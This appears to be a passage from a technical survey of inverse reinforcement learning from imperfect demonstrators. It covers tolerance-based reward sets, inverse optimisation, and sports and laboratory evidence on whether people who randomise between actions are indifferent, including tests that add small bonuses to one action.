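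The recovered reward can still favour the better action, because the analyst selects a reward that maximises the demonstrator's lead over a uniformly random policy. The demonstrator takes the better action 52% of the time and the random policy takes it 50% of the time, so this rule favours that action by as much as the tolerance permits. The tolerance allows a preference, and the action frequencies determine its direction. The method would therefore recover the same preference from an indifferent demonstrator who chose with the same frequencies.

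### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues intersect the feasible sets of several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal, because the analyst declares a separate tolerance ε_k for each demonstrator k. The main assumption is that these tolerances do not exclude any target reward, meaning any reward under which the true optimal policy is optimal.

In a one-state example from their proofs, the demonstrator presses the better of two buttons with probability 1−δ and the other with probability δ, and the allowed suboptimality is δ. With δ = 0.01 and inferred rewards that sum to 1, the better button's reward can be higher by any amount up to 1, while the other's can be higher by at most about 0.01. If no suboptimality were allowed, the two inferred rewards would have to be equal.

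Adding many demonstrators that always press the worse button, each with a tolerance of 1, does not change the feasible set, because with a tolerance that wide their behaviour excludes nothing. A maximum-entropy method instead adds up the likelihood of all the data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that, with enough of these demonstrators, it favours the worse button by any chosen amount below 1, even though it assigns them a different temperature. They construct a similar failure for a method that learns from rankings of demonstrations.

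#### When the set comes close to the right one

The error of the joint set is the largest shortfall that the true optimal policy has under any reward in the set. One theorem bounds this error by the distance between the optimal policy's frequencies and an average of the demonstrators' frequencies, plus the corresponding average of their tolerances. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences. Because return is linear in the frequencies, an average of demonstrators falls short by at most the average of their tolerances. Replacing that average with the optimal policy changes the return by at most the distance, because no reward exceeds 1.

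This guarantee is useful only if the demonstrators, taken together, already behave almost optimally. Suppose the optimal policy is to stay in state 1 forever. For a demonstrator that stays 99% of the time, the distance is 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.05. For the 70/30 demonstrator, the distance is 12/13, or about 0.92, and the observer learns almost nothing from the bound.

Another theorem does not need a demonstrator close to the optimum. Take a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, and compare it with some reference reward that makes the optimal policy optimal. For any demonstrator k, its shortfall under the wrong reward is the sum of three numbers:

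- the optimal policy's shortfall under the wrong reward
- the increase in the optimal policy's lead over k when the reference reward is replaced by the wrong one
- k's shortfall under the reference reward.

If the lead increases, and demonstrator k's shortfall under the reference reward is within δ of its tolerance, the sum exceeds ε_k, which excludes the wrong reward. If the analyst can find such a reference reward and demonstrator for every wrong reward, the error is at most δ. Finitely many demonstrators are enough when the same condition also holds for rewards whose error is exactly δ.

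Tight tolerances are better under the theorem, because a demonstrator with a generous tolerance rarely rules anything out. An observer cannot check the theorem's condition from recordings, since it depends on the frequencies of an optimal policy that nobody has demonstrated. The error also cannot reach zero if every tolerance is positive and some policies differ in their frequencies, because rewards close enough to the uniform one satisfy all the constraints, and some of these rank the optimal policy below others.

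#### Grid world

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move an agent from an entrance to an exit. The demonstrators were imperfect because they did not know some of the portals, and the experiment did not make them randomise. At an unknown portal, a demonstrator followed the best route that ignored portals. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps and had a tolerance of 0.1.

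In one condition, the k-th demonstrator knew the first k portals, so the demonstrators improved as their number grew. In the other, each demonstrator knew one portal, so only coverage improved. The scores are the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Condition | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better demonstrators | Tolerance sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
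| Better demonstrators | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Fixed quality, more coverage | Tolerance sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Fixed quality, more coverage | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

With fixed quality and 20 demonstrators, one demonstrator uses a given portal and 19 walk past it. The pooled record therefore looks like a single agent randomising at every entrance. The maximum-entropy method fits this record and tends to favour the common action, ignoring the portal. Exact consistency would make the two actions tie, but with separate tolerances, using the portal can be better.

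A weakness of the score is that the uniform reward would get a perfect 0, because every policy is optimal under it. The selection rule prevents this by maximising the demonstrators' lead over a baseline, so the results do show an advantage over maximum entropy. A stricter test would be to train an agent on the recovered reward and measure its return under the true one.

#### Arithmetic with a language model

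The second experiment used arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as addition and multiplication. Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of any other. Their errors again came from missing knowledge, not deliberate randomisation. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to score responses, and counted how often it scored the correct response above one with a single wrong tool name.

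Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators, the win rate was 0.702 with tolerance sets and 0.323 with maximum entropy, compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. With tolerance sets, the win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

A simplified version shows where the difference comes from. It has five situations, each with a frequency of 1/5 whatever the agent does, and in each the agent writes either the right tool or the placeholder. Each demonstrator writes the right tool in only one situation. The placeholder therefore appears 80% of the time in the pooled data, so under softmax choice its inferred reward is higher than the right tool's by α ln 4, or about 1.4α.

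With a tolerance of 0.1 for each demonstrator, the right tool can be better by 0.125 in every situation, because each demonstrator then loses 4 × 0.125/5 = 0.1. But the tolerances also allow the placeholder to be better. If rewards sum to 1, it can be better by 0.2 in every situation, and each demonstrator then loses only 0.04. Which preference the method selects depends on the baseline policy. In the experiment, the baseline wrote the placeholder for every call, and the selection rule was to find a reward under which the demonstrators did better than the baseline. The analyst therefore supplied the assumption that the placeholder was bad, and the tolerances kept the demonstrators' frequent use of it from counting as evidence that it was good.

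### When an optimal demonstrator is also available

If the observer also sees an optimal demonstrator, as Poiani and colleagues assume, the actions that demonstrator takes must still tie, and the imperfect demonstrators limit only the gaps of other actions. This limit has almost the same form as ε/d(s,a). An action's gap is at most the tolerance divided by the product of the discounted number of visits to the state and the probability of the action there.

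Their tolerance applies to the return from every starting state. In states the demonstrator seldom reaches, this is stricter than a tolerance on the return from the usual start alone, under which actions there could be much worse. Starting in a state counts as at least one visit, so an action's gap there is at most the tolerance divided by the action's probability. If an imperfect demonstrator always takes an action in a state, the gap cannot exceed the tolerance, however rarely the demonstrator reaches that state from the usual start.

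Action frequencies also affect how much data the observer needs. Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound for imperfect demonstrators that grows with 1/π_min, where π_min is the smallest probability the demonstrators give to any action they play. Unlike the bound for finding rare actions under exact consistency, it also grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. With imperfect demonstrators, the observer has to estimate how often they take an action, because that frequency limits the action's gap.

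### Grading rewards

An analyst can score each candidate reward by its shortfall instead of fixing a tolerance in advance. *Reward Compatibility* proposes this approach. A reward is more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the demonstrator's return under it is to the best possible return. The feasible reward set contains the rewards with zero shortfall.

Grading makes larger problems tractable. *Reward Compatibility* shows that no algorithm can efficiently learn the feasible set when the number of states is very large, even if rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. For the graded version, the paper gives an algorithm that needs data about the transition rule in an amount that grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. This amount grows at the same rate whether the demonstrator is optimal or imperfect.

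Rewards that produce the tie still score best. In the two-state process, the reward of 0.5, 0, 0.8 and 0 scores 0.046, while every exactly consistent reward, including the uniform one, scores 0. An analyst who picks the most compatible reward will therefore pick an exactly consistent one.

The paper also defines a feasible set for a demonstrator whose shortfall lies in a known range from L to U. If L is above zero, this set excludes every reward that makes the demonstrator exactly optimal, including the trivial ones. At least one played action must then be inferior, so the tie disappears. Suppose the 70/30 demonstrator falls short by between 0.02 and 0.05, and staying is the best choice in state 2. Then either moving out of state 1 is worse than staying by 0.09 to 0.22, or staying is worse than moving by 0.04 to 0.09. The observer can infer that the two actions differ in value, but not which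 one is better. The set of rewards is also no longer convex, so it is harder to search than a set with only an upper limit on the shortfall.

### Choosing the reward with the smallest gap

Operations researchers face the same problem in inverse linear optimisation, where they infer the objective of a linear program from an observed solution. If noise moves the solution into the interior of a full-dimensional polytope, only the zero objective makes it exactly optimal. One remedy is to choose the non-zero objective with the smallest optimality gap. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2019), in *Inverse Optimization*, derive this objective in closed form and show that it is perpendicular to the constraint closest to the observed point under the chosen measure of distance.

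The occupancy polytope needs a slightly different normalisation, because shaping rewards are non-zero but give every demonstrator a gap of zero. One way to exclude them is to require the slacks ξ(s,a) to sum to 1. For a fully mixed demonstrator with at least two actions in each state, the analyst then minimises Σ d(s,a) ξ(s,a), and the minimum puts all the slack on the least-visited state-action pair. That action is worse than the alternatives in its state by 1, the remaining actions in each state tie, and every policy that avoids the pair is optimal.

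Other ways of fixing the scale may select a different pair. But if the analyst fixes the scale with a norm of the reward, after removing its shaping part, some solution always has slack on just one pair. This is because the norm is a convex function of the slacks, and among slacks with a given gap, a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, where only one slack is positive.

The result can be odd. Suppose the demonstrator stays in state 1 on 99% of its visits there, and in state 2 stays 60% of the time and moves back 40%. It seldom reaches state 2, so moving back has the lowest frequency of the four state-action pairs, about 0.003. The method therefore ranks moving back below staying in state 2, and staying and moving in state 1 as equally good. If the analyst weights each slack by how often the demonstrator visits the state, the only inferior action is instead the one with the smallest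 share of choices within its state, which is moving out of state 1.

Chan, Lee and Terekhov also define a measure of fit, similar to R² in regression, which equals 1 minus the ratio of the smallest gap to the average gap over all constraints. The slacks add up to 1, so the average gap in the two-state process is 1/4. The fit is 0.99 because one frequency is very low. A high fit therefore does not show that the selected action is the one the demonstrator likes least.

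More data does not necessarily help. Suppose three buttons are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and a demonstrator presses them 90%, 6% and 4% of the time. The rewards that give the smallest gap are equal for the first two buttons and lower for the third, even with unlimited recordings. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2018), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, show more generally that methods that minimise violations of the optimality conditions can be statistically inconsistent, meaning that their estimates need not converge to the truth as the data grow. They instead minimise the distance between the observed decisions and those predicted by a candidate objective. They prove that their estimates are consistent under suitable conditions, but also that the resulting problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

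Their approach does not resolve the tie without a further assumption. Under the uniform reward every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, so the distance is zero. If the analyst requires a reward with a single optimal policy, the prediction must be a corner of the polytope. For the 70/30 demonstrator with γ = 0.5, the nearest corner in straight-line distance is staying in state 1 forever. With γ = 0.99, the demonstrator spends most of its discounted time in state 2, and the nearest corner is moving there immediately.

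Small errors in the data can also change which constraint is closest. Suppose the process starts in either of two states with equal probability and the demonstrator chooses each of two actions half the time, so all four state-action frequencies are 1/4. In almost any finite record, one frequency is lowest by chance, and the method reports the corresponding action as worse, although the demonstrator may be indifferent. To address this instability, Shahmoradi and Lee (2022), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, look for a set of objectives that fits a chosen share of the observations and remains valid when the data change slightly, instead of one objective fitted to all of them. Their approach requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is harder than solving the linear programs used for feasible reward sets.

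## Are people who randomise indifferent between their options?

An observer cannot tell from visit frequencies alone whether two actions that a demonstrator mixes are worth the same to it. In some settings, researchers can also measure the payoff of each action and compare it with how often people choose that action. Professional sport is the best studied of these because the outcome of every attempt is recorded.

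### Tennis serves

A tennis server aims at the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to guess which. As with the courier and the thief, equilibrium theory predicts that the receiver guesses in proportions that make the server equally likely to win the point either way, a forced tie that an outsider can measure.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, coded 3,026 first serves from videotapes of ten matches between top male professionals, mostly finals. They treated each server on each side of the court as a separate game, which gave 40 games. Across all the games, servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. The difference between the two win rates was significant at the 5% level in one of the 40 games, and chance alone would produce about two. A joint test of equal win rates in all 40 games gave a p-value of 0.852.

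Their data also show little sign that servers choose the more successful direction more often, as softmax choice would predict. In the 37 games where the server used one direction more than the other, the favoured direction accounted for 64% of serves. Servers won 65.3% of points when serving in that direction and 63.4% when serving in the other, a difference well within chance. In the nine games where the server favoured one direction at least 70% of the time, the win rates were 70.5% for the favoured direction and 70.1% for the other. Ken Rosewall served left on 93% of points from one side of the court and on 50% from the other. An observer who applied the softmax formula would infer a strong preference for serving left in the first case and no preference in the second.

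Ten matches are too few to detect small differences. In Walker and Wooders' numerical example, the receiver should guess left on two thirds of points. If all receivers guessed left on half of them instead, serving left would win 68.5% of points and serving right 61.0%. The joint test would detect this difference only 58% of the time.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) repeated the test in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, using 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches that a ball-tracking system recorded between 2005 and 2009.

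| Men's serves | Share to the left | Points won, left | Points won, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serve, right-hand court | 45.1% | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| First serve, left-hand court | 46.2% | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| Second serve, right-hand court | 30.0% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Second serve, left-hand court | 33.5% | 52.0% | 52.7% |

In the third row, servers chose the right on 70% of points, the same split as the two-state demonstrator, but won slightly more often when they served left. These averages could hide opposite differences between individual players, so Gauriot and colleagues also tested each server in each match. For men's first serves, they rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in 5.06% of cases, almost exactly the share expected by chance. Their joint test has a random component, so they ran it 10,000 times on the same data. It rejected equal win rates on men's first serves in only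 one run.

Women's results fit the theory less well. On first serves from the right-hand court, women won 57.9% of points to the left and 56.6% to the right, and the joint test for first serves rejected equal win rates in about 45% of runs. When Gauriot and colleagues split the matches by receiver rank, win rates were equal against higher-ranked receivers but clearly unequal against lower-ranked ones. So the receiver's skill at guessing determines whether the server's options are equally good, as the thief's strategy did for the courier.

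### A tie on average that fails in detail

Win rates that are equal in these tests may still differ in circumstances the tests leave out. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, add serves at the receiver's body as a third direction and model the whole service game, which the server wins by taking at least four points and leading by two. In their model, the chance of winning a point can depend on the score and on the directions of the two previous first serves, since players may do better when they repeat a movement. Equilibrium then requires every direction to give the same chance of winning the service game in each of 324 situations.

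Anderson and colleagues reject this requirement for most of the elite players they analysed. They also used dynamic programming to compute each server's best strategy against an opponent whose behaviour stays the same. That strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. The scoring rules turn small gains per point into large gains like this one. Raising the share of points a server wins from 50% to 55% raises the share of service games won from 50% to 62.3%.

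The computed gains are an upper estimate of what a player could achieve, because the best strategy is deterministic and a receiver would eventually learn it. Anderson and colleagues also calculate mixed strategies that are harder to detect and still improve the server's chances significantly.

The two sets of results are compatible. If serving left is better after some sequences of serves and worse after others, the differences can cancel in the average. The choice of state therefore matters in an inverse problem. The tie between left and right will roughly hold if the state includes only the side of the court, but it may fail if the state also includes the score and the previous serves.

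Servers also change direction too often for their choices to be independent. Walker and Wooders reject independence in a joint test (p = 0.001), and Gauriot and colleagues find the same pattern in their larger sample. So part of what looks like randomising is a response to the previous serve.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' losses mainly to wrong beliefs about the chances of winning with each serve. A model in which servers maximise their chance of winning the current point, given those beliefs, usually fits best. A server may therefore think the options are nearly equally good when they are not. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator knows the true transition rule. If the demonstrator believes in a different rule, the observer will wrongly attribute the effect of the demonstrator's beliefs to the demonstrator's reward.

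### Penalty kicks

Penalty kicks in football are a simpler test because the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds and the outcome is immediate. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues. Gauriot and colleagues report that the 2002 study found weak evidence against equal success across directions. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, the test rejected equal success at the 10% level for five kickers, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

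Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, collected 1,417 kicks taken between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Italy, Spain and England. Kickers have a natural side, which for a right-footed player is the goalkeeper's right. The chance of a goal depends on both players' choices:

| Kicker aims at | Goalkeeper dives to non-natural side | Goalkeeper dives to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Non-natural side | 58.3% | 95.0% |
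| Natural side | 92.9% | 69.9% |

For both sides to be equally good for the kicker, the goalkeeper must dive to the kicker's non-natural side 42.0% of the time. Goalkeepers actually did so 42.3% of the time, which gave kickers a 79.5% chance of scoring on one side and 79.6% on the other. Kickers nevertheless chose their natural side on 60% of kicks.

Palacios-Huerta tested whether 42 players, each with at least 30 penalties, were equally successful on both sides. He rejected equality at the 5% level for three players, when about two would be expected by chance, and the joint test gave a p-value of 0.389. With so few kicks per player, even a large difference can be statistically insignificant. One kicker scored 93% of the time on one side and 69% on the other, and the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

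The kicker is indifferent only when the goalkeeper's mixture is 42%. Each ten percentage points away from that opens a gap of about six points between the kicker's two sides. A kicker who knew that the goalkeeper would dive to the natural side would prefer the other side by 25 points.

*Professionals play minimax* pools all the goalkeepers a kicker faced. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, a field experiment in which the same pairs of footballers faced each other repeatedly, shows that pooling different opponents can make a test falsely reject equal success rates. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, also observed repeated pairs, this time of junior players, and obtained results consistent with the theory.

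Other sports give less support for indifference. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, argue that earlier field studies often had samples too small to reject equal success across options. They examined baseball pitches and American football plays, where data are plentiful, and concluded that pitchers throw too many fastballs and football teams pass too rarely.

### Players in the laboratory

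Students who play such games for small sums mix their actions, but the actions don't have equal success rates. In an experiment by O'Neill (1987), 25 pairs each played a card game 105 times, and the winner of each round received five cents. In equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each of three number cards 20% of the time. Walker and Wooders applied their test to O'Neill's data and found that the success rates of the joker and the number cards differed significantly at the 5% level for 10 of the 50 subjects. They also rejected the joint hypothesis that each subject was equally successful with both, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴.

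One subject won 83% of rounds with the joker and 21% with the number cards, but played the joker only a third of the time. The subject won 44 rounds, worth $2.20, and would have earned about $4.35 by always playing the joker if the opponent had not reacted. Exact consistency would require the joker and the number cards to be equally good for this subject, although the joker won about four times as often.

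Experience might explain the difference between students and professionals. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had both groups play a laboratory game with the same structure as a situation from the professionals' sport. The professionals came close to equalising payoffs and the students did not. But Gauriot and colleagues report that Levitt, List and Reiley (2010) could not replicate the result, and that Wooders (2010) argues the original data are inconsistent with equilibrium.

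### Repeated choices without an opponent

People also vary their choices when nobody is trying to outguess them. In probability-matching experiments, a subject repeatedly guesses which of two lamps will light. If the left lamp lights at random on 70% of trials, subjects often guess left about 70% of the time. They are right on about 58% of trials, like the imitator who could not see the light in state 1, but would be right on 70% if they always guessed left. So subjects keep making both guesses even though the two are not worth the same.

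Softmax choice fits this behaviour if α is about 0.47 of the value of a correct guess. The expected values of the two guesses differ by 0.4 of that value, so the log odds of guessing left are 0.4/0.47, or about 0.85. The same α predicts 60.4% left guesses when the left lamp lights 60% of the time, almost the same as matching. When the lamp lights 90% of the time, softmax predicts 84.5% left guesses and matching predicts 90%, so the two explanations are easier to distinguish at more extreme odds.

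Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave subjects the same questions several times. In one part of the experiment the repetitions were far apart. In another they came in a row, and the subjects knew it. In both parts, a large majority changed their answers between repetitions of the same question. Forgetting an earlier answer cannot explain the changes when the repetitions came in a row.

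Indifference could explain why subjects give different answers to the same question, but so could a wish to mix. If an experimenter pays out one answer at random, a subject who chooses lottery A twice and B once has in effect chosen a lottery that gives A with probability 2/3. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can offer a coin flip between A and B at a small price. An indifferent subject has no reason to pay, since either lottery is just as good and costs nothing. A subject who prefers one lottery but chooses noisily would do better to choose that lottery. Only a subject who values the mixture itself should pay, and some of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects did pay for a coin flip.

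### A small bonus on one action

When payoffs are unknown, as in most inverse problems, an observer can test whether two options are tied by changing their payoffs slightly. Suppose a demonstrator presses the left of two buttons 70% of the time and the right 30%, and both buttons return it to the same screen. The observer then adds a small reward b to every right press.

| Why the demonstrator uses both buttons | Response to the bonus on the right button |
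|---|---|
| Both are worth the same, and it optimises exactly | Presses right every time |
| Prefers left and chooses by softmax | Presses right 32% of the time at b = 0.1α and 50% at b = 0.85α |
| Prefers left and presses right by mistake | No change until b exceeds the advantage of left |
| Follows a hidden light, with 1 for the correct button and 0 for the wrong one | No change until b exceeds 1 |
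| Wants to use both, with diminishing value for each | Shifts gradually towards right |
| Faces an opponent who adapts | Switches at first, then may return to 70/30 |

Only an indifferent demonstrator without an opponent switches completely and permanently for an arbitrarily small bonus. A few observations are enough to tell this demonstrator from the others. At b = 0.1α, a softmax demonstrator would press right ten times in a row with probability about 1 in 85,000.

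The courier and the thief illustrate the last row. Suppose someone pays the courier an extra 0.1 for each river trip, whether or not the thief takes the load. If the thief kept watching the river 70% of the time, the courier should now always use the river. Once the thief responds, the new equilibrium has the thief watching the river 71% of the time, and the courier goes back to 70% road and 30% river. An observer who saw only the two equilibria would see no response to the bonus and might conclude that the courier had a strong preference for the road.

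The bonus also makes it possible to estimate the softmax temperature α, which choice frequencies without a bonus don't determine. Under softmax choice, a bonus of b for pressing right raises the log odds of pressing right by b/α. If a bonus of 0.5 raises the share of right presses from 30% to 41.4%, the log odds rise by 0.5, so α is 1 in the units of the bonus. The original 70/30 split then implies that left was worth 0.85 more than right in the same units.

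This measurement needs much more data than the test for a tie. An observer would need about 7,000 presses with the bonus and as many without it to detect a rise from 30% to 32% with 80% probability at the 5% significance level. If the bonus were large enough to raise the share to 50%, about 90 presses with it and 90 without it would be enough.

The size of the bonus also limits what the test can show. If the temperature is 0.001 and left is better by 0.00085, the demonstrator presses left 70% of the time. A bonus of 0.01 for pressing right is ten times the temperature, so this demonstrator presses right almost every time, as an indifferent one would. The observer can conclude only that any difference in value is smaller than the bonus. This is enough for many purposes, since a preference that a tiny bonus reverses has little effect on which policies are good.

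A demonstrator that doesn't respond to the bonus might not have noticed it. An indifferent person who presses left out of habit will keep doing so until the bonus is large enough to notice. To avoid this, the experimenter can announce the bonus or, for an artificial agent, add it to the reward and train the agent again.

In a process with several states, the observer must also take later rewards into account. In the two-state example where staying and moving tie in state 1, the reward is 0.5 for staying there, 0 for moving and 1 for staying in state 2. A bonus b for each move out of state 1 adds b to the value of leaving for good. A bonus b for each stay in state 1 adds 2b to the value of staying forever if γ = 0.5, and 100b if γ = 0.99. A bonus that looks negligible per step can therefore outweigh a real preference. Giving the bonus only once avoids this.

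### Changing the transitions

The observer can instead keep the rewards fixed and change what the actions do. Suppose moving out of state 1 starts to fail half the time. Under the tie reward above, moving is now worth 0.75 and staying is still worth 1. A demonstrator that was indifferent and optimises exactly will stop moving, however often it moved before.

Under this reward, a demonstrator that makes softmax choices between ordinary action values, with α = 1, stays 50% of the time before the change and 56% of the time after it. The demonstrator with the logarithmic objective instead stays less often after the change, as the shopping comparison showed.

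Adding a bonus and changing the transitions give different information. A bonus pulls an indifferent demonstrator towards the action that carries it, whatever the original reward was. After a change in transitions, the demonstrator's new choice shows which state it values more. But the observer cannot set the size of the change in value as precisely as with a bonus, because it depends on the unknown reward.

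The demonstrator must also know that the transitions have changed. If it needs many attempts to find out, its early behaviour reflects the old transitions, and some of its later variation may be exploration. The observer should therefore wait until behaviour settles before testing for a tie. Even then, the tennis results suggest that experienced people can hold wrong beliefs for years.

The active inverse reinforcement learning method described earlier also changes the transitions, but it does so to obtain a transferable reward. Its model includes a bonus for randomness, so it assumes a gradual response and does not test for one. An analyst could use the same data to test this assumption by fitting the noise model in one environment, predicting the choice shares in the next, and checking whether the demonstrator shifts by the predicted amount or switches completely.
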